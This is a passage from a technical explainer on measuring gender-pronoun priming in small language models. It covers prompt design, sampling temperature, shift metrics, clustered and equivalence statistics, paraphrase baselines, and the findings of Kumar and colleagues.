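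The prompt also contains the beginning of the model's reply, which has to be a short record with the label BLANK and a pronoun. The researchers write everything before the pronoun, so the model only has to supply the next word. It can produce at most six tokens, which leaves no room for discussion. Gemma had to write the whole reply because its input format didn't allow the researchers to start it. The researchers limited sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

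These restrictions almost eliminate unusable answers. Kumar and colleagues kept an answer only if it had the right format and contained one of the two pronouns. Every answer from GPT-OSS 20B, Llama and Qwen met both conditions, as did more than 99% of those from Phi-4 and Gemma in every setting. Discarding so few answers can't have changed the results much. It could in a test with a looser format, because if a model refused to guess, or wrote "they", more often after one prime than another, the remaining answers would not be a fair sample.

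A drawback of starting the reply for the model is that it can't reason first. Many current models, including GPT-OSS 20B, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the reply already ends where the pronoun belongs, the model can't first work out that customers pay and technicians repair, so the experiment measures its immediate response. Reasoning might reduce the shift, because the model could recognize that the passage contains no information about the customer. It might also have little effect, or lead the model to infer an unfounded connection between the two people. A tester could find out by leaving the reply empty, allowing a few thousand tokens and extracting the final pronoun.

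Models often choose an option because of its position in the list, so Kumar and colleagues offered "she, he" in half of the runs and "he, she" in the other half, a procedure known as counterbalancing. If a model tends to choose the first option, this favours "she" in one half and "he" in the other, and the effect roughly cancels out when the two halves are averaged.

Averaging over the two option orders can hide a model that ignores the passage and always picks the first option. Such a model answers "she" every time in one order and never in the other, so its average is 50% in all five context settings and it looks perfectly unbiased and invariant. The tester has to look at the two orders separately to see that it isn't doing the task. Kumar and colleagues did so in parts of their analysis, where they treated option order as one of the possible influences on the answer.

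### The models and the number of runs

The five models range from 7.6 to 22 billion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | Precision used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22 billion | 4-bit, its native format |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 4-bit |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | unquantized |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4-bit |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 4-bit |

Quantizing a model means storing its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, with fewer digits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Kumar and colleagues quantized four of the models but not Gemma, because of a known technical problem. Quantization can't explain why a model answers differently after "she" than after "he", since the same stored numbers produce both answers. But it could make a model more or less sensitive to the pronoun than its full version, so a difference between Gemma and the other four could come from the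 models themselves or from the precision of their parameters.

Kumar and colleagues chose five popular models that would run on a single graphics processor, partly because hospitals, governments and law firms may want to keep their data on their own machines. All five are small by the standards of 2026, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

Each model had to give at least 200 valid answers per template in each context setting. If each option order gets its own 200, the minimum per model is

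360 templates × 5 settings × 2 orders × 200 answers = 720,000 answers

The published counts suggest that the 200 covered both orders together, at least for some models. Gemma made 53,600 attempts with the masculine prime in each order, or about 149 per template. If so, the minimum is 360,000. The researchers collected far more. The five models made about 2.9 million attempts on the bare sentence and the two pronoun primes alone. Because each answer is short, a full run took about 14 hours per model.

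### Sampled answers and token probabilities

All these repetitions serve to estimate one number per prompt, the probability that the model answers "she". Kumar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and that choice affects the number. With two possible answers, the effect is easiest to see in the odds, the probability of "she" divided by the probability of "he":

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

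At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares the odds, which is how a 60% preference for "she" becomes 69%. Kumar and colleagues repeated their analyses for GPT-OSS 20B at 0.3 and 0.7, and the same formula gives the figures for those temperatures:

| Probability of "she" at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
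| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

A low temperature therefore makes some shifts look larger and others smaller. If a priming sentence raises the probability from 50% to 60%, the sampled answers at temperature 0.5 go from 50% to 69%, so the shift looks almost twice as large. If it raises the probability from 80% to 90%, the sampled answers go from 94% to 99%, and the shift looks half as large. Both sets of figures are valid, because people use models at various temperatures, but two studies can report different shifts for the same model only because they sampled at different temperatures. To compare the studies, a tester can convert their results to temperature 1. A rate of 80% at temperature 0.5 means odds of 4, whose square root is 2, so the probability at temperature 1 was about 67%.

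Rare answers are harder to recover. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 6.6%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers that to 0.5%, and 200 runs then have a better than one in three chance of containing no "she". In that case the tester would record a rate of zero, the same as for a model that never answers "she".

The alternative is to read the model's probabilities for "she" and "he" as the next token, as McMilin did. This method has no sampling noise, requires no conversion, and replaces hundreds of calls with one. The full design would need 360 × 5 × 2 = 3,600 calls per model. The prompt used by Kumar and colleagues allows both methods because the model writes the pronoun first.

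A tester who reads the probabilities directly has to add up those of all the tokens for the same word, because a model may split the probability between, for example, "she" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The tester should also check the total probability of the two pronouns. If "she" has 2% and "he" 1%, then "she" is twice as probable as "he", but the model would most likely have written another word. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. With a reasoning model, the probability of "she" depends on the reasoning the model has just written, which has often already settled the choice of pronoun, so the tester would have to sample many separate runs anyway.

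The two approaches can give conflicting results. Subramonian and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared them in tests of misgendering, which means referring to someone with the wrong pronoun. These tests have a right answer because the text states or shows which pronouns the person uses. In the probability-based version, the software tries each candidate pronoun in a blank and picks the one that makes the whole sentence most probable according to the model. In the generation-based version, the model continues the text for 50 tokens, and the software takes the first pronoun that appears. Subramonian and colleagues converted three datasets so that both versions could run on the same material, and tested models from the Llama, Mixtral and OLMo families. In 20.2% of cases, the two versions disagreed about whether the model had used the right pronoun.

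One reason is that a sampled answer isn't always the most probable one. In the analysis by Subramonian and colleagues, the probability that a single sampled pronoun differs from the model's favourite is at least

1 − (probability of the likeliest pronoun) / (total probability of all candidate pronouns)

For a model split 60 to 40, that is 40%. The other reason is the text after the blank. Someone who has read only "The technician told the customer" might expect the next pronoun to refer to the technician, but the words "could pay in cash" show that it refers to the customer. A test that scores the whole sentence takes these words into account, whereas a model that writes its own continuation isn't given them. The scoring rules add to the disagreement because they count a continuation without a pronoun as correct.

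Neither reason applies strongly to the pronoun experiment. Kumar and colleagues sample each prompt hundreds of times and use the share of "she" answers, so their result doesn't depend on one draw, and the model sees the end of the sentence before it answers. Sampled answers and token probabilities from that prompt should agree closely once the tester accounts for temperature. The 20.2% is instead a reason for caution about generalizing from filled-in blanks to ordinary writing. A model that picks "she" for the customer when it has to choose may not write "she" in its own story. Testing that automatically is difficult when the text mentions two people, because software that looks for the first pronoun can't tell whom it refers to. Subramonian and colleagues left out sentences about additional people for this reason.

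### Checking that the model understood the passage

Kumar and colleagues also asked each model three questions about every item, forty times each:

- Who does the blank refer to, the worker or the participant?
- What part of speech belongs in the blank?
- What is the gender of the other person?

The part-of-speech question tests whether the model can follow the task at all. The question about the other person's gender has a clear answer only after a pronoun prime. If the priming sentence contains "she had finished the repair", the technician is a woman, and a model that can't report this has missed the information that is supposed to influence it.

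The question about the blank matters most for interpreting the results, because a model that mistakes the customer for the technician would be consistent in using the technician's pronoun.

A small calculation shows how much misreading could contribute. Imagine that a model reads 74% of the items correctly, the best score among the five, and chooses between the pronouns at random in those, without any influence from the prime. In the other 26% it believes that the blank is the technician and uses the technician's pronoun. After the feminine prime it would answer "she" in

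0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.63

of the runs, and after the masculine prime in 0.37. That is a gap of 26 percentage points from a model that never lets one person's gender influence its guess about another's.

A model's average score can't show whether this happened, so it is better to use the questions to screen individual items. A tester would keep only the items where the model names the right person in, say, at least 36 of the 40 runs, and recompute the gap between the two primes. If the gap disappears, misreading was the likely cause. If it stays about the same, the technician's pronoun is influencing the model's answer even though the model can identify who the blank refers to.

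The screen should require a correct answer for both sentences of a pair. Otherwise, a model that always names the technician would pass every item in which the technician is the correct answer. FLAN-T5-xl scored 89 out of 100 on WinoPron overall, but Gautam and colleagues found that it reliably told the two sentences apart in only 51.4% of pairs.

A wrong answer may also result from how the question is worded. Gautam and colleagues used ten wordings to ask who a pronoun referred to, with and without a list of options. They also wrote simpler versions of their sentences that mention only one person, so that a failure there would point to a problem with the task rather than with telling two people apart. The FLAN-T5 models generally did worse on these simpler sentences because some of the prompts still offered two people to choose from. If a model fails the comprehension question in one wording,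 the tester should therefore try another before dropping the item.

Asking the comprehension questions in a separate conversation is safer, because one of them mentions "male", "female" and "nonbinary", and Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can change which pronouns a model uses. The tester should also use the same items, those the model passed, in all five context settings. Otherwise the settings would differ in their sentences as well as their primes. Different models will pass different items, so a comparison between models should use only the items that all of them passed.

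## Measuring a shift and comparing it with ordinary sensitivity to wording

After the runs, a tester has the share of "she" answers for each template in each context setting. In an invented example, a model chooses "she" for the customer 70 times in 200 without a priming sentence and 120 times in 200 after "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair", so the share rises from 0.35 to 0.60. The tester still has to decide how to express the size of that shift and find out whether a harmless edit of similar length would have moved the answers just as far.

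### Putting a number on the shift

Let p be the share of "she" without the prime and q the share with it. The simplest measure is the difference in proportions, q − p, which is 0.25 here. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited runs would give, is

√( p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200 ) = √( 0.2275/200 + 0.24/200 ) ≈ 0.048

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.16 to 0.34. Two batches of responses to the same prompt would almost never differ this much by chance.

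Other common measures give very different numbers for the same shift:

| Measure | Formula with two possible answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in proportions | q − p | 0.25 |
| Total variation distance | size of q − p, ignoring its sign | 0.25 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(q, p) | q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) | 0.19 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ D(p, m) + ½ D(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2 | 0.046 bits |
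| Mutual information of setting and answer | sum of P(s, a) log₂[P(s, a)/(P(s)P(a))] over settings s and answers a | 0.046 bits |
| Expected flip rate, one run of each version | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) | 0.53 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.02 |

The difference in proportions is the easiest measure to interpret, and its sign shows which pronoun became more common. But when a tester averages it over templates, a rise on one template cancels a fall on another.

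Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible answers, so it also works with three or more options, such as when "they" is allowed. Because the distance is never negative, averaging it doesn't cancel out opposite shifts, but it doesn't cancel out noise either. Two batches of 200 runs of the same prompt, with a true rate of 35%, will differ by about 0.04 on average, so an average distance of 0.04 is no evidence of an effect. The two divergences are also never negative, so noise inflates them too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses this with a null test, which runs two independent samples from an unchanged model through the whole analysis. The gap between them shows how much apparent change is only noise.

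The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how poorly the unprimed rates predict the primed answers. Its unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. Kumar and colleagues compute it for each template and report the average. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a shift. It also depends on which distribution comes first, though the order hardly matters in this example (0.186 bits one way, 0.183 the other).

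The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, so their order doesn't matter and the result is always between 0 and 1 bit. The number is hard to interpret on its own, and both divergences give extra weight to changes near certainty. A rise from 0 to 0.10 has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.052 bits, slightly more than a rise from 0.35 to 0.60, although it affects fewer than half as many answers.

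Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Kumar and colleagues compute it between a feature of the prompt and the pronoun the model chooses. This puts a two-valued feature, such as the priming pronoun, on the same scale as a continuous one, such as a stereotype rating. With equally many runs in two settings, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers in those settings. It doesn't show direction. A model that always copies the priming pronoun and a model that always picks the opposite one both score a full bit. Other researchers compute mutual information between a model's answers before and after an edit, where a high value means the answers are stable.

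### Why the flip rate understates a shift

The flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes, seems to need no statistics, but it includes all the changes that would have happened anyway. In the example, two runs of the unprimed prompt disagree 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time, and two runs of the primed prompt disagree 48% of the time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the exact relation for a choice between two answers:

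expected flip rate = average of the two self-disagreement rates + (q − p)²

In this example, the flip rate is 0.4675 + 0.0625 = 0.53. A shift of 25 percentage points adds only about 6 points to the flip rate, and a shift of 10 points adds only 1. So a flip rate no higher than the model's rate of disagreement with itself is not evidence that the edit had no effect.

The tester also has to rerun both versions. If a prime raises the share of "she" from 0.60 to 0.90, the expected flip rate between the two versions is 42%, which is lower than the 48% rate at which two runs of the first version disagree. If the tester reran only the first version, the edit would seem only to have made the model's answers more consistent.

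How often a model disagrees with itself also depends on the question. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran a simulated clinical assistant on unchanged cases, its decision on whether to escalate to intensive care differed in 2.2% of pairs of runs, and its decision on whether to flag caution about a controlled substance differed in 17.9%. They recommend testing for direction with an exact McNemar test. Applied to pronouns, this test counts how many items changed from "he" to "she" and how many changed from "she" to "he", then checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would likely produce if both directions were equally probable.

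A regression coefficient with a sign expresses both direction and size. The tester codes the feminine prime as d = +1 and the masculine prime as d = −1, then fits

change in log-odds of "she" = β × d + error

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the example, they rise by 1.02, from −0.62 to +0.41. If the masculine prime lowered the share of "she" from 0.35 to 0.25, the log-odds would fall by 0.48, and β would be the average of the rise and the fall, 0.75. β is positive when the model tends to repeat the technician's gender and negative when it tends to choose the opposite.

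Log-odds shifts are also easy to convert between temperatures. For example, a shift of 1.02 at a temperature of 0.5 is a shift of 0.51 at a temperature of 1. However, β merges the two primes. If "she" has a strong effect and "he" has almost none, β gives one intermediate number for both, so it makes sense to report the two shifts separately as well.

### Templates where the model always gives the same answer

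Suppose a model answers "he" in all 200 unprimed runs and "she" in 20 of 200 after the feminine prime. Then p is 0 and q is 0.10, and the first term of the Kullback-Leibler formula is 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0), which is infinite. The divergence is also infinite when the unprimed rate is exactly 1 and the primed rate is lower. If the rate is instead 0.10 before the prime and 0 after it, the divergence is only 0.15 bits.

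If the divergence for one template is infinite, the average over all templates is infinite too. Kumar and colleagues plot templates with rates of exactly 0 and 1 but give no rule for handling these rates in their formula. Their average divergences are finite, so they must have used an unstated rule or had no template whose rates make the divergence infinite.

A common fix is to add a small constant to each count. Adding half an answer to each pronoun's count turns 0 out of 200 into 0.5 out of 201, and the divergence in the example becomes 0.41 bits. But the result depends on the constant: adding one whole answer gives 0.32 bits, and a hundredth of an answer gives 0.96. Log-odds have the same problem, since they are infinite at proportions of 0 and 1.

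A measure that stays finite is safer. The difference in proportions is 0.10 whatever the constant, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't need one. Testers can also use the token probabilities where they are available, since these are rarely exactly zero. Anyone who still wants to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence should state the constant, show the result with another one, and report how many templates the constant affected. Dropping those templates would be worse, because they are the ones where the prime disturbed an apparently certain answer.

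### From one template to templates in general

The standard error of 0.048 applies only to the sentence about paying in cash. Running that sentence 20,000 times in each setting would reduce the error to 0.005, but the tester would learn nothing more about counselors and patients.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of questions that the tester could have asked. With n templates and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

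( variance between templates + average variance of a single answer / K ) / n

Collecting more answers per template shrinks only the second term. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Suppose the shift in the pronoun test varies across the 360 templates with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average shift is then 0.30/√360, or about 0.016. Pooling 72,000 answers per setting would give about 0.0025, roughly a sixth of the correct value.

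Even 360 overstates the number of independent observations. WinoPron has only 60 pairs of people, with six templates for each pair, and the two sentences in an item swap places as prime and target. If all six templates for each pair, such as the technician and the customer, shifted together, the effective sample size would be 60 and the standard error would be 0.039. The true standard error is probably between 0.016 and 0.039. Miller's clustered standard errors adjust for this kind of overlap. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error.

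Resampling, also known as bootstrapping, handles the overlap without a special formula:

1. Draw 60 pairs of people at random from the 60, with replacement, so that some pairs come up twice and others not at all.
2. For each pair drawn, take all six templates with their answers in every context setting.
3. Compute the average shift.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

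Keeping the settings together in step 2 preserves the pairing. Some templates favour "she" under every prime. Comparing each template with itself removes that variation from the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

When a test has few cases, repeating them cannot bring the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) below a certain minimum. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models medical cases that were identical except for the patient's race and sex. Six of the cases were their own. If identity made no difference, each case's average difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the six cases would have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs.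 The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. That is too high to survive a correction for comparing seven patient identities with the reference patient, so they relied mainly on 50 cases written by a clinician.

### Many tests, and results that find nothing

If no prime has any effect, one test in twenty will still come out significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A tester who checks five models, four primes and three grammatical forms runs 60 tests and should expect three false positives.

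The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/60 or about 0.0008. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it slightly for each subsequent one, which gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Young and Matthews applied it to the 1,386 comparisons in their second study and found none significant. *evalci (2026)*, a Python library, offers clustered, paired and corrected tests for language model evaluations.

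A result that isn't significant can mean that the effect is tiny or that the test was too weak to find it. As Singh (2026) writes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, "Detection is not certification." To show that a shift is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin m, the smallest shift that would matter. They then have to reject two hypotheses, that the true shift is −m or lower and that it is +m or higher. In practice, they check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

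Suppose the average shift is 0.01 and the equivalence margin is ±0.05. If the standard error is 0.016, the 90% interval runs from about −0.016 to 0.036, and the tester can call the two settings equivalent. If the standard error is 0.039, the interval runs from about −0.054 to 0.074. It crosses the margin at both ends, so the tester can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

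In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied the names on otherwise identical applications, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. An earlier study had reported that models rank some minority applicants up to 0.067 positions lower, so they used that as their margin. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. For loans and medical triage, the limits were 0.132 and 0.232, so they couldn't rule out a penalty as large as the published one. Similarly, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in rated pain of more than one point on a 0-to-10 scale, but in their first study they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations.

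For pronouns, a margin of about five percentage points seems defensible. People in the same scene tend to share a gender, so a reasonable reader might shift by a few points. A tester who finds any fixed margin arbitrary can instead report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* does.

An average shift near zero doesn't show that rewording leaves the model's answers unchanged, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Singh examined 145 comparisons in which a compressed model scored exactly as well as the original. In 128 of them, the two versions got different items right. To catch shifts that cancel out, the tester should also average the size of each template's shift, ignoring its direction, and compare that average with the same figure from a null test.

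### What else changes when a word changes

A significant shift shows that the edit changed the answers, but not which part of the edit was responsible. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a whole family of bias tests. To test whether a patient's gender affects a diagnosis, a researcher has to express gender in words. They can change "man" to "woman", change the pronouns or add a line that states the gender, but each of these also makes incidental changes to the vocabulary, the grammar and the tokens the model reads. If different ways of expressing the same gender have different effects, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure.

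To separate the effect of an edit from ordinary sensitivity to wording, one study compared the edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text without changing the meaning. It used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out those where gender is medically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed them 14.1% of the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is not clear evidence of bias.

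A 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and in 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but only it showed some sign of sensitivity to gender in particular.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of rewritten tokens in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make almost any small edit look harmless by comparison. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite each case up to 50 times until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. For a gender swap that changed one token out of 58, the matching paraphrase replaced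 "somewhat" with "fairly".

### Four bias tests with a paraphrase baseline

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had doctors and language models answer treatment questions about several versions of the same cases. They concluded that models and people react differently to changes in gender and style. Yang and colleagues reran part of this with 100 cases and two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrasing ("maybe", "I think") or added colourful language ("really", exclamation marks). They asked three questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed resources such as lab tests.

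With five measures, there were 120 tests, and five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12. All five involved colourful language and none involved gender. They all came from the smaller model and from only two of the three questions. The colourful edits were the hardest to match with paraphrases, since some were several times as long as the original case. Some paraphrases changed less text than the edit did, which may have exaggerated the effect of colourful language.

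When each edit was compared only with repeated runs of the same prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a real change, including two for the gender swap on the larger model. Only 2 of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues point out that the two analyses use different statistics, so the baseline may not account for all of the drop from 14 to 2.

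A method that finds so little might be too strict, so they ran two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. For the negative control, they kept the same question and made the patient one year older. The larger model showed no significant effect on any of the five measures. The smaller one showed an effect only on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which was barely significant (p = 0.046). In simulations with no real effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

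The positive control shows only that the method can detect an enormous effect. Yang and colleagues tested a subtler one using *Bias-in-Bios*, a collection of professional biographies, by having two Qwen models decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with a paraphrase. This shift was highly significant across 4,472 biographies, but it changed few answers because the models' log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect was detectable from the flip rate in only one of the two models, but from both divergences and the regression in both models.

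Yang and colleagues' re-analysis of Q-Pain, a set of cases about prescribing pain relief, is less decisive. The original study had found racial differences in the old model GPT-2. The re-analysis found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, but in four of the five a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because race and wording could both have an effect. In a separate regression test, the two newer Qwen models showed no significant tendency to deny treatment more often to Black or Asian patients than to White ones.

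The last re-analysis, of a benchmark called DiscrimEval, is the one I would treat most carefully.

The dataset contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, with the person's age, race and gender filled in. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase on any of the five measures.

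Those measures mostly compare how much the answers change, not whether they change in a consistent direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, while changing the race raises them by 1 every time. The two edits could have similar divergences, but only the change of race systematically favours a group. Yang and colleagues didn't run their signed regression on this benchmark, so their result doesn't exclude a consistent shift in one direction.

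They also caution that a paraphrase may not preserve the meaning perfectly. In a medical case, a slight change of emphasis can make a patient sound more or less reliable. These changes in meaning inflate the baseline, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. Most of these analyses use only 50 to 100 cases, so a null result means that the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase, not that the edit had no effect.

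### A baseline for one changed pronoun

Kumar and colleagues did not use a paraphrase baseline. A test doesn't need one to show that a model's answers are not invariant, as long as an irrelevant edit changes them by more than sampling noise. If replacing "finished" with "completed" changed the pronoun the model used for the customer, that would be a failure too. A baseline is needed to attribute the change specifically to the gender of the priming pronoun.

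Changing "she" to "he" in the priming sentence alters one of the passage's 20 words. Paraphrasing the whole passage would alter far more, which would set too high a threshold for the pronoun's effect. It could also change the target sentence, which this test is supposed to hold fixed. The unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", also change too much because they replace the entire prime.

The most suitable baseline is another one-word change in the priming sentence that keeps the pronoun and the meaning:

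| Version of the priming sentence | Invented share of "she" |
|---|---|
| The technician told the customer she had finished the repair. | 0.60 |
| The technician told the customer he had finished the repair. | 0.30 |
| The technician told the customer she had completed the repair. | 0.57 |
| The technician informed the customer she had finished the repair. | 0.64 |

Here the pronoun changes the share by 0.30, and the two synonyms change it by 0.03 and 0.04, so the pronoun's excess over the synonyms is about 0.27. The tester would compute this excess for every template and resample by pairs of people to get its confidence interval. Using several synonyms matters because any one of them might have an unexpected association. The tester should also make the same substitutions in the masculine prime and use the same number of runs for each version, so that noise affects them all about equally.

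The closest control for comparing the bare target sentence with a primed one is the same prime without a pronoun ("the repair was finished"), ideally in several wordings.

Even if synonyms shift the answers as much as the pronoun does, the direction of the shifts could still distinguish an effect of gender from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Ordinary sensitivity should shift the answers towards "she" on some templates and towards "he" on others. If the feminine prime raises the share of "she" relative to the masculine prime on nearly every template, that consistency is evidence of an effect of gender.

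## What the pronoun experiments found

All five models that Kumar and colleagues tested were more likely to write "she" for the customer after reading "she" for the technician. With no priming sentence, Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen leaned towards "he" and Llama leaned slightly towards "she". GPT-OSS 20B had no overall lean, and its rates of "she" across the templates formed a roughly bell-shaped curve around 50%.

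The masculine prime had a weaker effect, lowering the share of "she" slightly in most models and strongly only in GPT-OSS. Kumar and colleagues show these shifts in graphs without listing the values, so the directions are clearer than the sizes.

The unrelated sentences, "The sky is blue" and "North is south", also changed the answers, but much less in four of the models, where both pronoun primes produced a larger average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the bare sentence than either unrelated sentence did. In Llama, an unrelated sentence could change the answers about as much as a pronoun prime, so the change from the bare sentence to a primed one is poor evidence that Llama was reacting to the pronoun. Llama's answers also differed between the feminine and masculine primes, which is better evidence because those passages differ by only one word.

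### Why "she" had a larger effect than "he"

In every model, the answers moved further from the unprimed ones after the feminine prime than after the masculine one. Part of this may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model copies the priming pronoun in a fraction c of runs and otherwise answers as it would have without a prime. If its usual share of "she" is p, then

rise after "she" = c(1 − p)

fall after "he" = cp

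With c = 0.4 and p = 0.2, the share of "she" rises by 32 percentage points after the feminine prime and falls by only 8 after the masculine one. The fall is smaller because the model already writes "he" most of the time, so a masculine prime can't raise that share by much.

That could explain the results for Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen. But the same formula predicts roughly equal effects in GPT-OSS, which had no lean, and a larger effect from the masculine prime in Llama, which leaned towards "she". The feminine prime still had the larger effect in both models. Perhaps models copy "she" more readily than "he". Or perhaps the rest of the priming sentence pushes answers towards "she" whatever its pronoun, which would add to the effect of the feminine prime and offset part of the masculine one. Testing the suggested prime without a pronoun ("the repair was finished") would help to decide between these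 explanations.

### The link with stereotypes

Kumar and colleagues expected any lean to follow cultural stereotypes. To check this, they used stereotype ratings from a dataset that Misersky and others published in 2014. Each rating is people's average judgement of how likely someone in a given role is to be a woman or a man. They chose these ratings over employment statistics because half of the roles, such as customer, are not occupations, and because earlier work had found that models' biases follow people's perceptions more closely than the statistics. Ratings were available for the person in the blank in 279 of the 360 templates.

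They then computed a Spearman correlation, which ranks the templates once by rating and once by the share of "she" and measures how well the two rankings agree. Without a prime, the correlation was significant in every model except Gemma. With a pronoun prime, it was significant only in Llama after the masculine prime, where it was weaker than without a prime.

This does not quite show that the stereotypes stopped mattering. With 279 templates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.12 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If a prime lowered the correlation from 0.20 to 0.10, it would no longer be significant, but the drop itself could still be due to chance. Each role also appears in three grammatical forms, so the 279 templates cover at most 93 roles. If the three templates for a role behave alike, the threshold is closer to 0.20. A better test would compare the two correlations directly, resampling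 whole pairs of people as described earlier.

A prime can also hide a stereotype by pushing the answers to an extreme. If a model writes "she" in nearly every run after the feminine prime, the templates are almost tied, so ranking them reveals little. The token probability of "she" might still be higher for a nurse than for a mechanic.

A researcher who used only the bare sentences would have found significant stereotyping in four of the five models, but adding the feminine prime before the same sentences would have reduced that to none.

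### Which features predicted the answer

Kumar and colleagues computed the mutual information between the model's answer and five features of the prompt:

- the priming pronoun, if there was one
- whether the blank stood for the worker or the other person
- the stereotype rating of the person in the blank
- the grammatical form of the missing pronoun
- the option order

When a pronoun prime was present, its gender was the most informative feature in most of the models. The effect was largest in GPT-OSS and smallest in Llama, but even in Llama the prime's gender was more informative than the stereotype rating.

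Without a prime, the order in which the prompt listed "she" and "he" was generally much more informative about the answer than the stereotype rating of the person's occupation, such as mechanic or nurse. The even split in GPT-OSS could therefore hide a preference for one position in the list, because averaging over the two orders cancels it out.

The option order became less informative about the chosen pronoun in all five models when a pronoun prime was present. A plausible reason is that the bare sentence contains no grounds for choosing either pronoun, so the choice depends on their order in the list. A prime adds information that may then affect the choice, even though it is about the wrong person.

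The ranking of features depends partly on which roles the test contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "she" in 60% of runs for roles associated with women, 40% for roles associated with men and 50% for neutral roles. If the test has equal numbers of feminine and masculine roles and no neutral ones, the stereotype carries 0.029 bits of information about the answer. If half of the roles are neutral, it carries half as much, even though the model treats each kind of role the same as before. The priming pronoun is always feminine or masculine, so using only strongly stereotyped roles would narrow the gap between the two features.

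Setting the temperature to 0.3 or 0.7 only modestly changed GPT-OSS's answer distributions. At higher temperatures, the priming pronoun in primed prompts and the option order in unprimed prompts became less informative about the answers, as expected when the answers are more random.

### An earlier test in which the text gives the answer

The customer's gender is unknown, so a model that copies the technician's pronoun is not contradicting anything. An earlier experiment showed that a second person's pronoun can also displace one that the text has stated. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced a dataset called RUFF with more than five million items. An item in the same style would be:

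> The technician was tired because she had slept badly. The customer was hungry because he had missed lunch. The technician said that BLANK had finished the repair.

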